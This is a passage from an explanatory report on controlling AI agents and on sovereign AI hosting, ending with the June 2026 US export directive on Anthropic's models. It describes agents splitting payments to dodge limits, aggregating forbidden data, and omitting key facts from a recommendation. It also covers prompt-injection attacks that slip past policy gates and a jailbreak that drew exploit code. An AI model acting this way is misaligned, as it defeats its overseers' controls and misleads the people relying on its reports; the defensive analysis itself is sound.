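If a second policy, which limits the number of steps, gives 0.1, the reply scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The company sets thresholds above which it pauses the agent or ends the task. The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, which is not true of two rules about outgoing mail. Many low scores could also combine to block a step that no single policy would block, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. For example, twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a total of 0.64.

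They also propose a risk budget for all the company's agents together, which limits the expected sum of each task's score at its final step. Taken literally, this budget can miss the salary e-mail. If a person approves the reply by mistake and the agent then files a note as its last step, the outgoing-data policy gives that step a score of 0. Kaptein and colleagues state that the paper contains no experiments. In the product they describe, the scores indicate severity and have not yet been calibrated as probabilities.

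The outgoing-data policy is also imprecise. It would stop a reply that said only "we paid your invoice on Monday", because it tracks what the agent has accessed and ignores what the e-mail contains. Schneider and colleagues accept this imprecision and apply their restriction before work begins. They label each session with the sensitivity of its most confidential tool, and the label can rise but never fall. Their system refuses to start any session that combines a tool for confidential data with one that sends data outside the company. The officer would have to run the payroll check and the invoice reply as two separate sessions.

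In a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 policies, Schneider and colleagues' strict mode refused 79.2% of policy pairs and a looser mode refused 42.5%. For groups of three policies, the figures were 95.5% and 60.5%. These percentages come from counting combinations of policies, so they measure how restrictive the rules are, not how many attacks were stopped or tasks lost.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, avoid some of this loss by generating a new policy for each task. A model writes the policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Suppose the officer wants to send the March salaries to the company's pension provider, which a general rule against outgoing salary data would block. A simplified Sapien policy could read:

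```
read_file(path="salaries-march") . send_email(to="payroll@pension.example")
```

The dot means "and then". Even an agent under an attacker's full control can't send the file to anyone else, but it can falsify the figures, because this policy doesn't restrict the text of the e-mail. Sapien can use another model to answer a yes-or-no question about the text, but an attacker may deceive that model too.

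### One decision, several enforcement points

Sending the salary e-mail involves the network, the sign-in service, the machine that runs the agent and the file store. Each of these usually has its own rules and log, and each may approve its part without knowing about the others. Tallam's five-plane architecture takes the decision away from them and gives it to a *reasoning plane*, which sees the agent's plan, the chain of delegation and the history of the session. Four existing planes then carry it out:

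- The network plane limits which services the agent can reach.
- The identity plane issues the short-lived credential.
- The endpoint plane checks the machine and software on which the agent runs.
- The data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve. (Tallam uses the term for the systems that guard a company's data, a different meaning from the one in networking.)

In NIST's terms, the reasoning plane is the policy decision point and the other four planes are enforcement points. Each enforcement point reports whether it did its part, and the system joins these reports to the decision in a single evidence record. If an action must wait for a plane's response and that plane fails, the action stops. For minor actions, a company may let a plane report later and undo the action if something went wrong. This does not work for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail.

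The reasoning plane can step in at seven *mediation points*. The right-hand column applies them to the salary task.

| Mediation point | What the agent is about to do | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | Settle on its steps | Ask a manager about a plan that reads salaries and writes to outsiders |
| Context retrieval | Fetch documents | Offer only the March file |
| Tool selection | Choose a tool | Remove the right to send e-mail outside |
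| Argument generation | Fill in the details of the call | Replace names with codes |
| Action commit | Run the call | Hold it until a second check finishes |
| Output return | Take in the tool's reply | Delete raw personal data from the reply |
| Audit emission | Close the record | Check that the record is complete |

Tallam lists six kinds of intervention: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's rights, modifying the action, deferring it until a condition is met, and rolling it back. A flat refusal counts as a permanent pause. When Tallam replayed a confidential read followed by an outside message, the engine narrowed the agent's rights.

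The evidence record has to be built so that no one can hide a step undetected. Tallam linked the records so that each contains a fingerprint of the one before, then deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, missing those at the end, where no later record refers to the deleted one. Regularly certifying the latest fingerprint raised detection to 100%.

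Most agent software cannot yet support the whole design. Every agent runtime allows a tool call to be intercepted just before it runs, but few expose the agent's plan, which Tallam considers the most valuable point to intercept. The evidence so far covers only the decision engine, which took an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. The agents and the four enforcement planes were simulated, and Tallam leaves testing with live agents to others. Concentrating decisions also creates a risk, because anyone who steals administrator rights over the reasoning plane controls every agent beneath it.

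### What the checks stop and what they cost

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on customer-service tasks and a separate set of attacks. Tiffany and colleagues ran Gemini and Claude models on 97 short office tasks and 108 longer ones. The table gives results without and with the control.

| Test | Violations or successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
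|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, direct attacks | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues, telecom part of the attack set | 55.1% → 2.4% | About 75% in both |
| Tiffany and colleagues, short tasks | 100% → 4.8–6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 |
| Tiffany and colleagues, long tasks | 100% → 35.4% | Within 4% |

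The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, so violations were rare even without a gate. The small drop in completed tasks could be chance. The fall from 53.1% to 12.5% occurred because the agents in that test had permission to read but not to change anything, so most jobs that required a change failed. Telecom tasks rarely required a change, and their completion rate did not fall. The 5.9% therefore overstates how well the gate would protect a company that lets its agents do useful work.

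The 100% in the last two rows is an assumption. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. This is harsher than the usual test, in which the model itself may ignore the attack. A plain list of permitted tools stopped 82.7–86.8% of the attacks on short tasks. On long tasks, where the attacks used tools the task needed, it stopped only 32.4%, half as many as Sapien did.

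Blocking an agent's actions can raise or lower its success rate, depending on the work. In *NOMOS* (2026), a gate raised success on airline tasks but cut the completion of harmless tasks by up to 76 percentage points in a set where legitimate work can look identical to an attack. Success rose on the airline tasks because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which makes the task fail, while blocking the call gives the agent a chance to find another way. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) shows the same effect with a few lines of ordinary code. A fall in total success can also be an improvement if the lost successes came from breaking rules, so *The Verifier Tax* (2026) counts safe and unsafe successes separately.

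Telling the agent why the gate refused a call also helps. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents that received only a refusal completed 68.9% of the customer-service tasks, a significant loss, and often tried the same call again. Agents that were told which rule they had broken and given a hint completed 70.9%. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models that received a warning about the order or number of calls repeated the offending call less than 1.1% of the time, though the warnings led one model to make roughly six extra calls per run and another roughly ten.

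Sapien's fixed checks took less than a millisecond per step. Writing a policy for each task raised the average time for a long task from 548 to 679 seconds. It raised the time for short tasks from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, depending on the model, a delay that an employee waiting for a reply would notice.

In both sets, over 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of a text. One attack in the long-task set tries to make the agent describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent opens the right files and saves the summary in the right place, so a rule about tools and file names would not catch the attack. Sankar and colleagues found the same limit. In customer-service and travel episodes, attacks that do their harm through the agent's written reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate, compared with 41.0% without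 it.

### Missing standards and opaque agents

Forrester, a research firm that evaluates this market, supports agent control planes but argues in *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) that two large gaps remain. The first is that an agent has no portable identity. Its model, tools, permissions and spending limit should travel with it from the software that builds it to the software that runs it, but no mature standard format exists for this. The second is that there is no common message for telling another vendor's platform that an agent has lost access to a tool. A company with agents on several platforms has to build these links by hand.

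NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and a World Wide Web Consortium group is aiming for standards on agent communication by 2026–2027. Of 47 vendors that Forrester polled, 79% regarded agent control planes as a distinct product category, though a poll of vendors is little evidence that their products work together. Microsoft (2026) has extended Agent 365 to show agents built on AWS and Google platforms, and planned a June 2026 preview of software that blocks a coding agent while it runs. Seeing agents across clouds helps a company inventory them, but it does not give them an identity that other vendors accept. In the meantime, a company can protect its own tools by accepting only agents with credentials the company issued.

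Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* also objects that a company buying an agent from outside gets a description of what the agent can do and claims about how it behaves, but can't inspect its code, prompts or reasoning. Forrester proposes tests for a company's controls. In one, an agent limited to $1,000 per payment pays $5,000 in five transfers. In another, an agent retrieves 200 customer records one at a time, each with permission, and assembles a database that nobody may export. In a third, five agents each contact the same customer once, though the policy allows only one contact a day.

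Several of these can be caught without seeing the agent's reasoning. Some vendors tie each payment to an invoice and allow only one payment per invoice. This works if the invoice number comes from the accounts system; otherwise the agent could invent five. Tallam would require approval for any action that pays out money, whichever tool the agent uses. That would catch the split payment, but it would also send every small refund to a person, who may soon approve them without looking. Other vendors don't let the agent plan, and instead give it one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that this removes the ability the company bought the agent for.

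These replies assume the agent acts through the company's own systems. If it runs on its vendor's servers and the vendor supplies only logs, Kaptein and colleagues concede that the company can check the agent's actions only afterwards.

In Forrester's hardest test, an agent recommends a supplier to a procurement manager based on price, delivery time and past dealings, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager approves, and the log shows a correct approval. No check on the agent's tool calls would catch the omission. The company would have to show the manager the supplier's file directly from its own records, so that the decision does not depend on the agent's summary.

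## Keeping AI computation and data under one country's law

In TechTarget, Cathal McCarthy of Kore.ai, which sells a platform for AI agents, splits the region of an endpoint into five facts: where the data rests, where inference runs, where the model weights sit, who holds the encryption keys, and who operates the orchestration and identity layers (the software that directs requests and decides who may sign in). A different party in a different country can control each one, but the checks described so far often treat the region as a single fact.

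### Five answers for one hospital

If a hospital in Zurich uses Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock and chooses routing within Europe, AWS may process its requests in another country. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* explains this set-up and includes a log entry for a call routed this way in October 2025. The call arrived in Zurich, but the `inferenceRegion` field shows that AWS's region in Spain processed it.

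| Question | Answer | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data rest? | In the Zurich region, along with the logs | Switzerland |
| Where does inference run? | In any of seven regions; in Spain for the logged call | Spain |
| Where do the weights sit? | Presumably in all seven regions, since a region needs a copy to run the model | Seven countries |
| Who holds the keys? | AWS or the hospital, depending on the hospital's settings | United States or Switzerland |
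| Who operates orchestration and identity? | AWS, which stores users' roles and permissions in Virginia | United States |

The last row surprises many customers because AWS runs a single identity control plane for all its commercial regions, in northern Virginia. Each region has its own data plane that checks requests locally, according to AWS's *Global services*. The hospital's doctors can therefore sign in without contacting the control plane in Virginia, but an administrator who changes a permission changes a record in the United States.

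The arrangement may be legal. AWS points out that Switzerland recognises the data protection of all the EU countries on the list. It adds that since September 2024 Switzerland has accepted transfers to American companies certified under a Swiss-US framework. AWS also cites opinions by a Swiss law firm, Laux Lawyers, that hospitals, banks and public authorities may process sensitive data abroad with suitable safeguards. AWS has a commercial interest in that reading, and the hospital would need its own lawyer's view. But even a lawful arrangement puts the patient's data within reach of Swiss, Spanish and American authorities, which may be more than the hospital's board wants.

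The hospital can't exclude only Spain, because requests fail if a company-wide rule in its AWS account blocks any region on the European list, even if the others remain open. It could choose a model that runs only in Zurich, but fewer models are available that way. When AWS introduced this routing in Zurich, it offered one of the new models, Cohere's Embed v4, only with global routing. AWS also suggests giving the application a role that can read only data allowed to leave Switzerland, so that the rest never gets into a prompt.

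### From a region setting to a disconnected site

Designs that companies sell as "sovereign" differ mainly in who could keep the system running without the vendor. The table orders five of these designs from least to most independent.

| Design | What works if the vendor link is cut | Models | Updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region setting on a global cloud | Requests under existing permissions | Wide choice, with gaps in some regions | Automatic | Often above the price of global routing |
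| Separate sovereign cloud | The whole cloud, by design | Narrower choice | Depend on the vendor's global developers | A second set of accounts to manage |
| Vendor-run system in the customer's building | Uncertain, because the vendor's staff run it | Can include closed models | The vendor installs them | Dedicated machines, space and power |
| Customer-run stack | Models inside the boundary | Mostly open-weight | The customer installs them | Machines and specialist staff |
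| Disconnected site | Everything | Only what someone has brought inside | Someone carries them in | As above, plus the work of each transfer |

A region setting is the easiest option to buy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), customers could start running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in August 2026 with routing only between Mumbai and Hyderabad. They pay more for this restriction, since global routing is cheaper for OpenAI's models too, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) confirms. If the connection to Virginia breaks, the regional data planes keep checking sign-ins, but nobody can change permissions. The vendor can still decide to withdraw the service.

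The AWS European Sovereign Cloud goes much further. Help Net Security reported in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* (2026) that it opened in January 2026 with a first region in the German state of Brandenburg. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, describes a cloud that is physically and logically separate from other AWS regions. It has its own systems for identity, accounts and billing, so an ordinary AWS account gives no access to it. It also has its own name servers, certificate authority and security operations centre. Only staff in the EU can access the machines, and AWS is gradually moving to a workforce made up entirely of EU citizens.

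Customers' roles, permissions and resource labels stay in the EU along with their content, so customers can answer the identity question that the Zurich hospital could not. Some operational data, such as internal system metrics, may still leave the EU because AWS's global teams use it to plan capacity and monitor performance.

AWS says the sovereign cloud can run indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Its European staff have independent access to a copy of the source code they need for maintenance, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. But AWS's global teams still develop the services, so in a long separation the European staff could run and repair the existing services but would probably stop receiving new features and models.

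Customers of AWS's European Sovereign Cloud already give up some choice of models. Fröhlich and Söldner reported in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that in May 2026 AWS was still planning to add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. In September, Google's Gemma 4 became the first family of open-weight models available there, in three sizes, according to 최 (2026) in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*. Requests to Gemma 4 run only in Brandenburg, and the sovereign cloud has no global routing, so an administrator can't switch it on by mistake.

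A customer can also have the vendor's machines in its own building. On December 2, 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that Claude models can run in customers' data centres on systems called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the rest. Prompts and responses stay on the customer's premises. McCarthy's questions about data, inference and weights therefore have local answers, but the answer to the question about operation is still AWS. For a closed model this may be the only option available, because a developer that handed over its weights would lose control of them.

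In a customer-run stack, the customer also takes over operation. IBM's Sovereign Core lets an organisation host models inside its own boundary, choose who may use each one, and check an agent's actions against policy before they run. Administrators can also offer selected external models in the same catalogue. Using an external model sends data outside the boundary again, and the model becomes unavailable if the connection fails, so adding even one can reduce the organisation's independence.

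The direction of network connections also matters. An article from the CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, describes OpenChoreo, a platform in which each country has its own data plane. The data planes open connections to a shared control plane, which never connects to them, so the machines with sensitive data need no port open to incoming connections from the internet. If a data plane loses the link, it keeps serving its users under the last instructions it received. The drawback is that the customer has to monitor, upgrade and back up every extra cluster of machines.

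An "air-gapped" site has no connection to insecure networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a product for US agencies in which Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. An agency runs the models on its own machines, trains them further on its own data and owns the resulting weights. Palantir's software controls which data each user may see. No vendor can switch off the models remotely. NVIDIA calls open models frontier-level, but it is describing its own product. The agency gets each new release only when someone brings it into the site, though it can keep improving its copy with local data in the meantime.

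### What keys and confidential computing prove

Most organisations will stay connected to a vendor, and many try to compensate with encryption. The protection it gives them depends on who holds the key and when someone has to use it.

If the provider holds the key to a stored file, it can decrypt the file whenever someone compels it to. AWS lets customers import their own keys into its key service or keep them in an external key store that the customer controls. With an external store, AWS has to send a request to the customer's system each time it needs to unlock something. If the customer refuses, AWS can produce only encrypted text, even under a court order. But if the external store fails, the customer is locked out of its own data.

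The AI service may also make copies. Bedrock can log the full text of every prompt and answer if the customer turns logging on. If the hospital controls the key to its patient files but leaves AWS holding the key to the logs, AWS has access to much of the same information.

Neither kind of key protects a prompt while the model processes it, because the machine has to decrypt the text first. *Confidential computing* is meant to protect the prompt during this step. The processor encrypts the running program's memory so the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read it. The customer's key store releases the key only to a machine that passes remote attestation.

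*When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) points out that the proof covers the chip and its software but not the chip's location, because a signature proves who made a statement about location, not whether it is true. Anyone with physical access to the machine can weaken the proof, so the customer still has to trust whoever guards the building.

AWS makes a similar promise about Nitro, the system that runs its virtual machines, stating in its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' content there. NCC Group, a British security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The review is better evidence than the promise alone, but it covers only the design, while a customer can use attestation to check the particular machine that will handle its data. In both cases the customer still depends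 on suppliers. Das counts processors, firmware, certificate authorities and vendors' signing systems among the things a customer has to trust, and a company that can sign new firmware can change what the machine does. A customer would notice such a change only if it accepts specific versions and rejects all others.

In an AWS AI Factory, the customer wants to hide its prompts from AWS and Anthropic, while Anthropic wants to protect its model weights in a building that the customer controls. Amazon says the system meets security requirements set by Anthropic, and that neither AWS's operators nor Anthropic can see customers' content.

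### Why location does not settle jurisdiction

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a valid order require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored in another country. Keeping data on a server in Brandenburg therefore does not by itself put it beyond the reach of US authorities.

In official testimony in France in 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government under a legally justified order, according to an article from The Register reposted on SoylentNews. According to the same article, the French provider OVH has a similar problem. European ownership gives only limited protection if the provider also does business in a country whose courts can give it orders.

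In response, AWS cites its record and its company structure. It says that since July 2020, when it began publishing the figure, no law-enforcement request has led it to disclose to the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States. That record is reassuring about past practice, but it isn't a legal limit, and a future order could force AWS to disclose such content. AWS also promises to refer authorities to the customer, notify the customer where it can, and challenge requests that conflict with EU law.

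A German parent company and three German subsidiaries run the AWS sovereign cloud, under managers who are EU citizens living in the EU. Requests for restricted data have to go through staff who are bound by EU law. The design paper described a four-member advisory board with one independent member, and the board AWS set up has five members, two of them unaffiliated with Amazon. This structure makes it harder to argue that the American parent controls the data. But Amazon still owns the German companies, and PPC Land concludes that exposure under the CLOUD Act potentially remains. The protection would depend on how a court weighs Amazon's ownership against the European staff's power to refuse requests.

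*AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Isik, 2026) divides digital sovereignty into data sovereignty, which covers where data resides and which operators can access it, and operational sovereignty, which covers resilience, independence and transparency. Isik is the chief technologist for AWS's sovereign cloud, and the definition suits what AWS can deliver but leaves out who owns the operator. The CNCF article is more direct about the limits of its own platform, which can reduce the amount of data exposed to a foreign law by splitting a system into national planes but cannot change which law the operator is under.

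A customer worried about foreign court orders therefore has two options. It can choose an operator outside the foreign court's reach, or it can ensure that the operator has no readable data to hand over. An external key store provides this second protection for stored files, and confidential computing is meant to do the same for prompts.

### How the EU grades sovereignty

The European Commission buys cloud services itself, so it has had to turn these distinctions into scores. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework measures providers against eight objectives, including legal and operational matters, supply chain transparency, technological openness and security. The lowest level, SEAL-0, is for providers that show a complete lack of sovereignty, according to the Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), and the highest is SEAL-4.

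In April 2026 the European Commission used the framework to award a €180 million contract to four providers (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). All four are European, but one, a partnership led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that non-European technology can meet the minimum level if the provider operates it under a strict framework. The involvement of a large American provider still lowered one consortium's score, according to *EUR 180 Million for Sovereign Cloud* by the Swiss cloud company VSHN.

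The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, would put grades of this kind into law. It would also have member states assess sovereignty risks and would set up a common procurement framework for public bodies, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Parliament and the Council decide on the proposal together under the ordinary legislative procedure, so the details may change.

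Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the four proposed levels. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to the AWS European Sovereign Cloud and is not an official rating.

| Level | Main requirement | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Meets it |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from third countries | Arguable: it can run alone, but global teams develop its software |
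| 3 | Criteria on EU ownership, control and personnel | Unlikely: the staff are in the EU, but Amazon is the owner |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no interference from third countries | No |

A region setting on a global cloud would reach level 1 at most. Levels 3 and 4 concern facts such as who owns the operator. No technical check inside the cloud can establish these facts, so a public buyer would need company records and contracts as well as attestation reports.

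### Computing abroad with approval at home

Every design so far tries to bring computation closer to the country that uses it, which is expensive, and many countries have no machines that could run the largest models. Das proposes leaving the computation where it is and keeping the power to act on its results. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, which develops internet standards. It expires on March 14, 2027 unless Das updates it.

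One of its examples is a government that uses a foreign AI service to assess claims for flood relief:

1. The foreign service analyses a claim and recommends paying 25,000 units of local currency to applicant 472.
2. Software turns the recommendation into a *candidate act*, a record of the recipient, amount, purpose, programme and payment system. It has no effect yet.
3. An *authority plane* under the government's control checks that the applicant is enrolled, the amount is within the limit, money remains in the budget and nobody has already paid the claim. It may also ask officials to approve.
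4. If everything is in order, it issues a short-lived approval that is cryptographically tied to this one payment.
5. The treasury's payment gateway recomputes the fingerprint of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the approval. If they match, it marks the approval as used and then pays.

If someone changes the amount to 250,000 in transit, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway rejects the payment. It also rejects a change to 30,000, even though that is within the programme's limit, because the approval was for a different payment. A crash between marking the approval as used and paying can lose the payment.

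In NIST's terms, the authority plane is a policy decision point and the payment gateway is an enforcement point. These parts resemble the gates for agents' tool calls, but here one country keeps control of decisions and enforcement while another supplies the AI. To avoid a long-distance query for each action, the system fetches policies and checks attestation in advance, leaving only a short local check at the time of the action.

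Das wrote a Python prototype that passes all 741 of its tests, 260 of them specific to this design. Approving, checking and carrying out a simulated payment took 2.2 milliseconds on average, not counting network trips or a real payment ledger. The tests show that the logic is consistent, but they use made-up countries and providers. In a real treasury, the protection would fail if the foreign service kept a password that let it pay by another route. Such a route would violate Anderson's condition that every access go through the check, and Das treats any deployment that has one as incomplete.

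The design is weak against harm that needs no approval. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's history to a foreign diagnostic model. The model can't write a diagnosis into the hospital's records until the hospital approves it, but the provider's machine already holds the history in readable form. An employee there may copy it, or the provider may hand it over under a local order. The copy never passes through the hospital's gateway, so the hospital has no chance to refuse it. Das concedes that the design does not stop a foreign machine from reading what it receives and cannot override foreign law.

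The hospital could apply the check earlier and require approval to send the history. Das's scheme allows this, since calling a foreign service with protected content can count as a protected act. But like the gateway's residency check, this approval only lets the hospital decide whether the history leaves, and gives no control over it afterward.

Das recommends confidential computing, encryption and sending less data to reduce the exposure. The hospital could replace names with codes, send the coded history to a machine that has passed attestation, and approve the result in its own country. This combination is reasonable, but a detailed medical history can identify a patient without a name, and the hospital would depend on the foreign chip and its guardians for secrecy. It would also depend on the provider to keep the service running, because the authority to refuse a diagnosis would not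 help if the provider stopped supplying them.

The design works better when the input is harmless and the action is dangerous. In another of Das's examples, a foreign model predicts floods from satellite images and weather data and proposes an emergency alert for three districts. Little is lost if the provider keeps the weather data. If someone changes the alert to cover the whole country, the national telecoms gateway blocks it.

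## Deciding who may use a provider's model

A provider has to decide whether its government and its own terms allow it to serve a customer, but it sees only an account, a payment and a stream of requests. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, bars customers in some countries, including China. In September 2025 it also barred companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic a rule about nationality, which the company had no way to apply.

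### What each signal can prove

| Signal | What it can help prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Place | A VPN, which relays traffic through a server elsewhere, shows the server's country |
| Payment card | Place, through the country of the issuing bank | People move, and keep or borrow cards |
| Phone number | Place, through the country code | Sellers rent out numbers that receive sign-up codes |
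| Identity document with a live selfie | Identity, and nationality if it is a passport | The holder can lend the account afterwards |
| Company records | Ownership | Owners can use stand-ins, and shares change hands |
| Reseller's report on its customers | Whatever the reseller checked | The reseller loses money when it turns a customer away |

None of these signals proves purpose, and even when they all agree, they can be insufficient to apply a rule. A software engineer who is a Canadian citizen living in California on a work visa might have a network address, bank card and phone number that all correctly point to the United States. She qualifies under a rule based on location. A rule that excludes foreign nationals should keep her out, but nothing in her account shows that she is one. Her driving licence wouldn't help either, because an ordinary California licence doesn't state citizenship.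 A passport would show that she is Canadian, but relying on passports would wrongly exclude a German colleague with a green card, since US export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. To decide both cases correctly, the provider needs their immigration status.

Business accounts make it harder for a provider to tell who is using its model, because a company's staff, and often the customers of its own product, may all share one access key. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for everything done under its account and require it to help Anthropic verify its identity and use. The customer may not resell the service without approval or give access to anyone whom US export law excludes. This leaves the customer to check its users, whom it knows better than Anthropic does but also earns money from. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes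 that the customer has broken these rules, without first proving a breach.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

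Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A law-firm overview on Mondaq (2026) puts the time to comply at 90 minutes.

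Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The letter does not require the public notice and comment that a regulation does. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. The reasons behind it are not known.

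Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for every customer. In control-plane terms, the check failed closed, meaning that the system refused everybody because it lacked a fact the rule depended on. Blocking foreign network addresses would have been less drastic, but the Canadian engineer in California would have kept access, putting Anthropic in breach. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

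Access came back in stages.

| Date | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases the models | The public in supported countries | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts named partners | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, once Anthropic reconnects them |
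| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement | The public again, from July 1 | The approved US organisations, with talks about other partners continuing |

In the letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners. The exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, counted more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption made the rule much easier to enforce because Anthropic no longer had to know anyone's nationality. It only had to know whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, which a provider can check exactly.

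Four days later Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, he did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security problems on its own initiative. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before release. It also promised to report significant misuse and new ways around its safeguards quickly, to set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. These commitments do not bind its competitors, and Anthropic has asked for regulation that would apply the same rules to all developers of frontier models.

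### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the episode involved a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and reluctantly turned to export controls when chief executive Dario Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

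Anthropic identifies the source as a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later ran the report's tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos. It still trained a new *classifier*, a smaller model that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often.

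Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account has a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised the issue.

Asked about the decision at a congressional hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call," referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments did not review the decision and that no such review was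 required.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The government has published no evaluation. The order in which access returned fits the jailbreak account a little better than the one about Chinese access. Commerce first released the model with fewer safeguards, to organisations it had approved, and held back the public version until Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. But a worry about Chinese access would also be a reason to start with a short list.

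Behind the dispute over facts, Hoefer sees two theories of when a government should restrict a model. Under the incremental-risk theory, it should do so only if the model materially adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the capability-based theory, a sensitive ability is enough, whatever other models can do. Anthropic's tests count as a defence only under the first. The argument for the second is that a capability can't be taken back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The second theory is also easier to administer, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the theory puts few limits on which provider could get the next letter.

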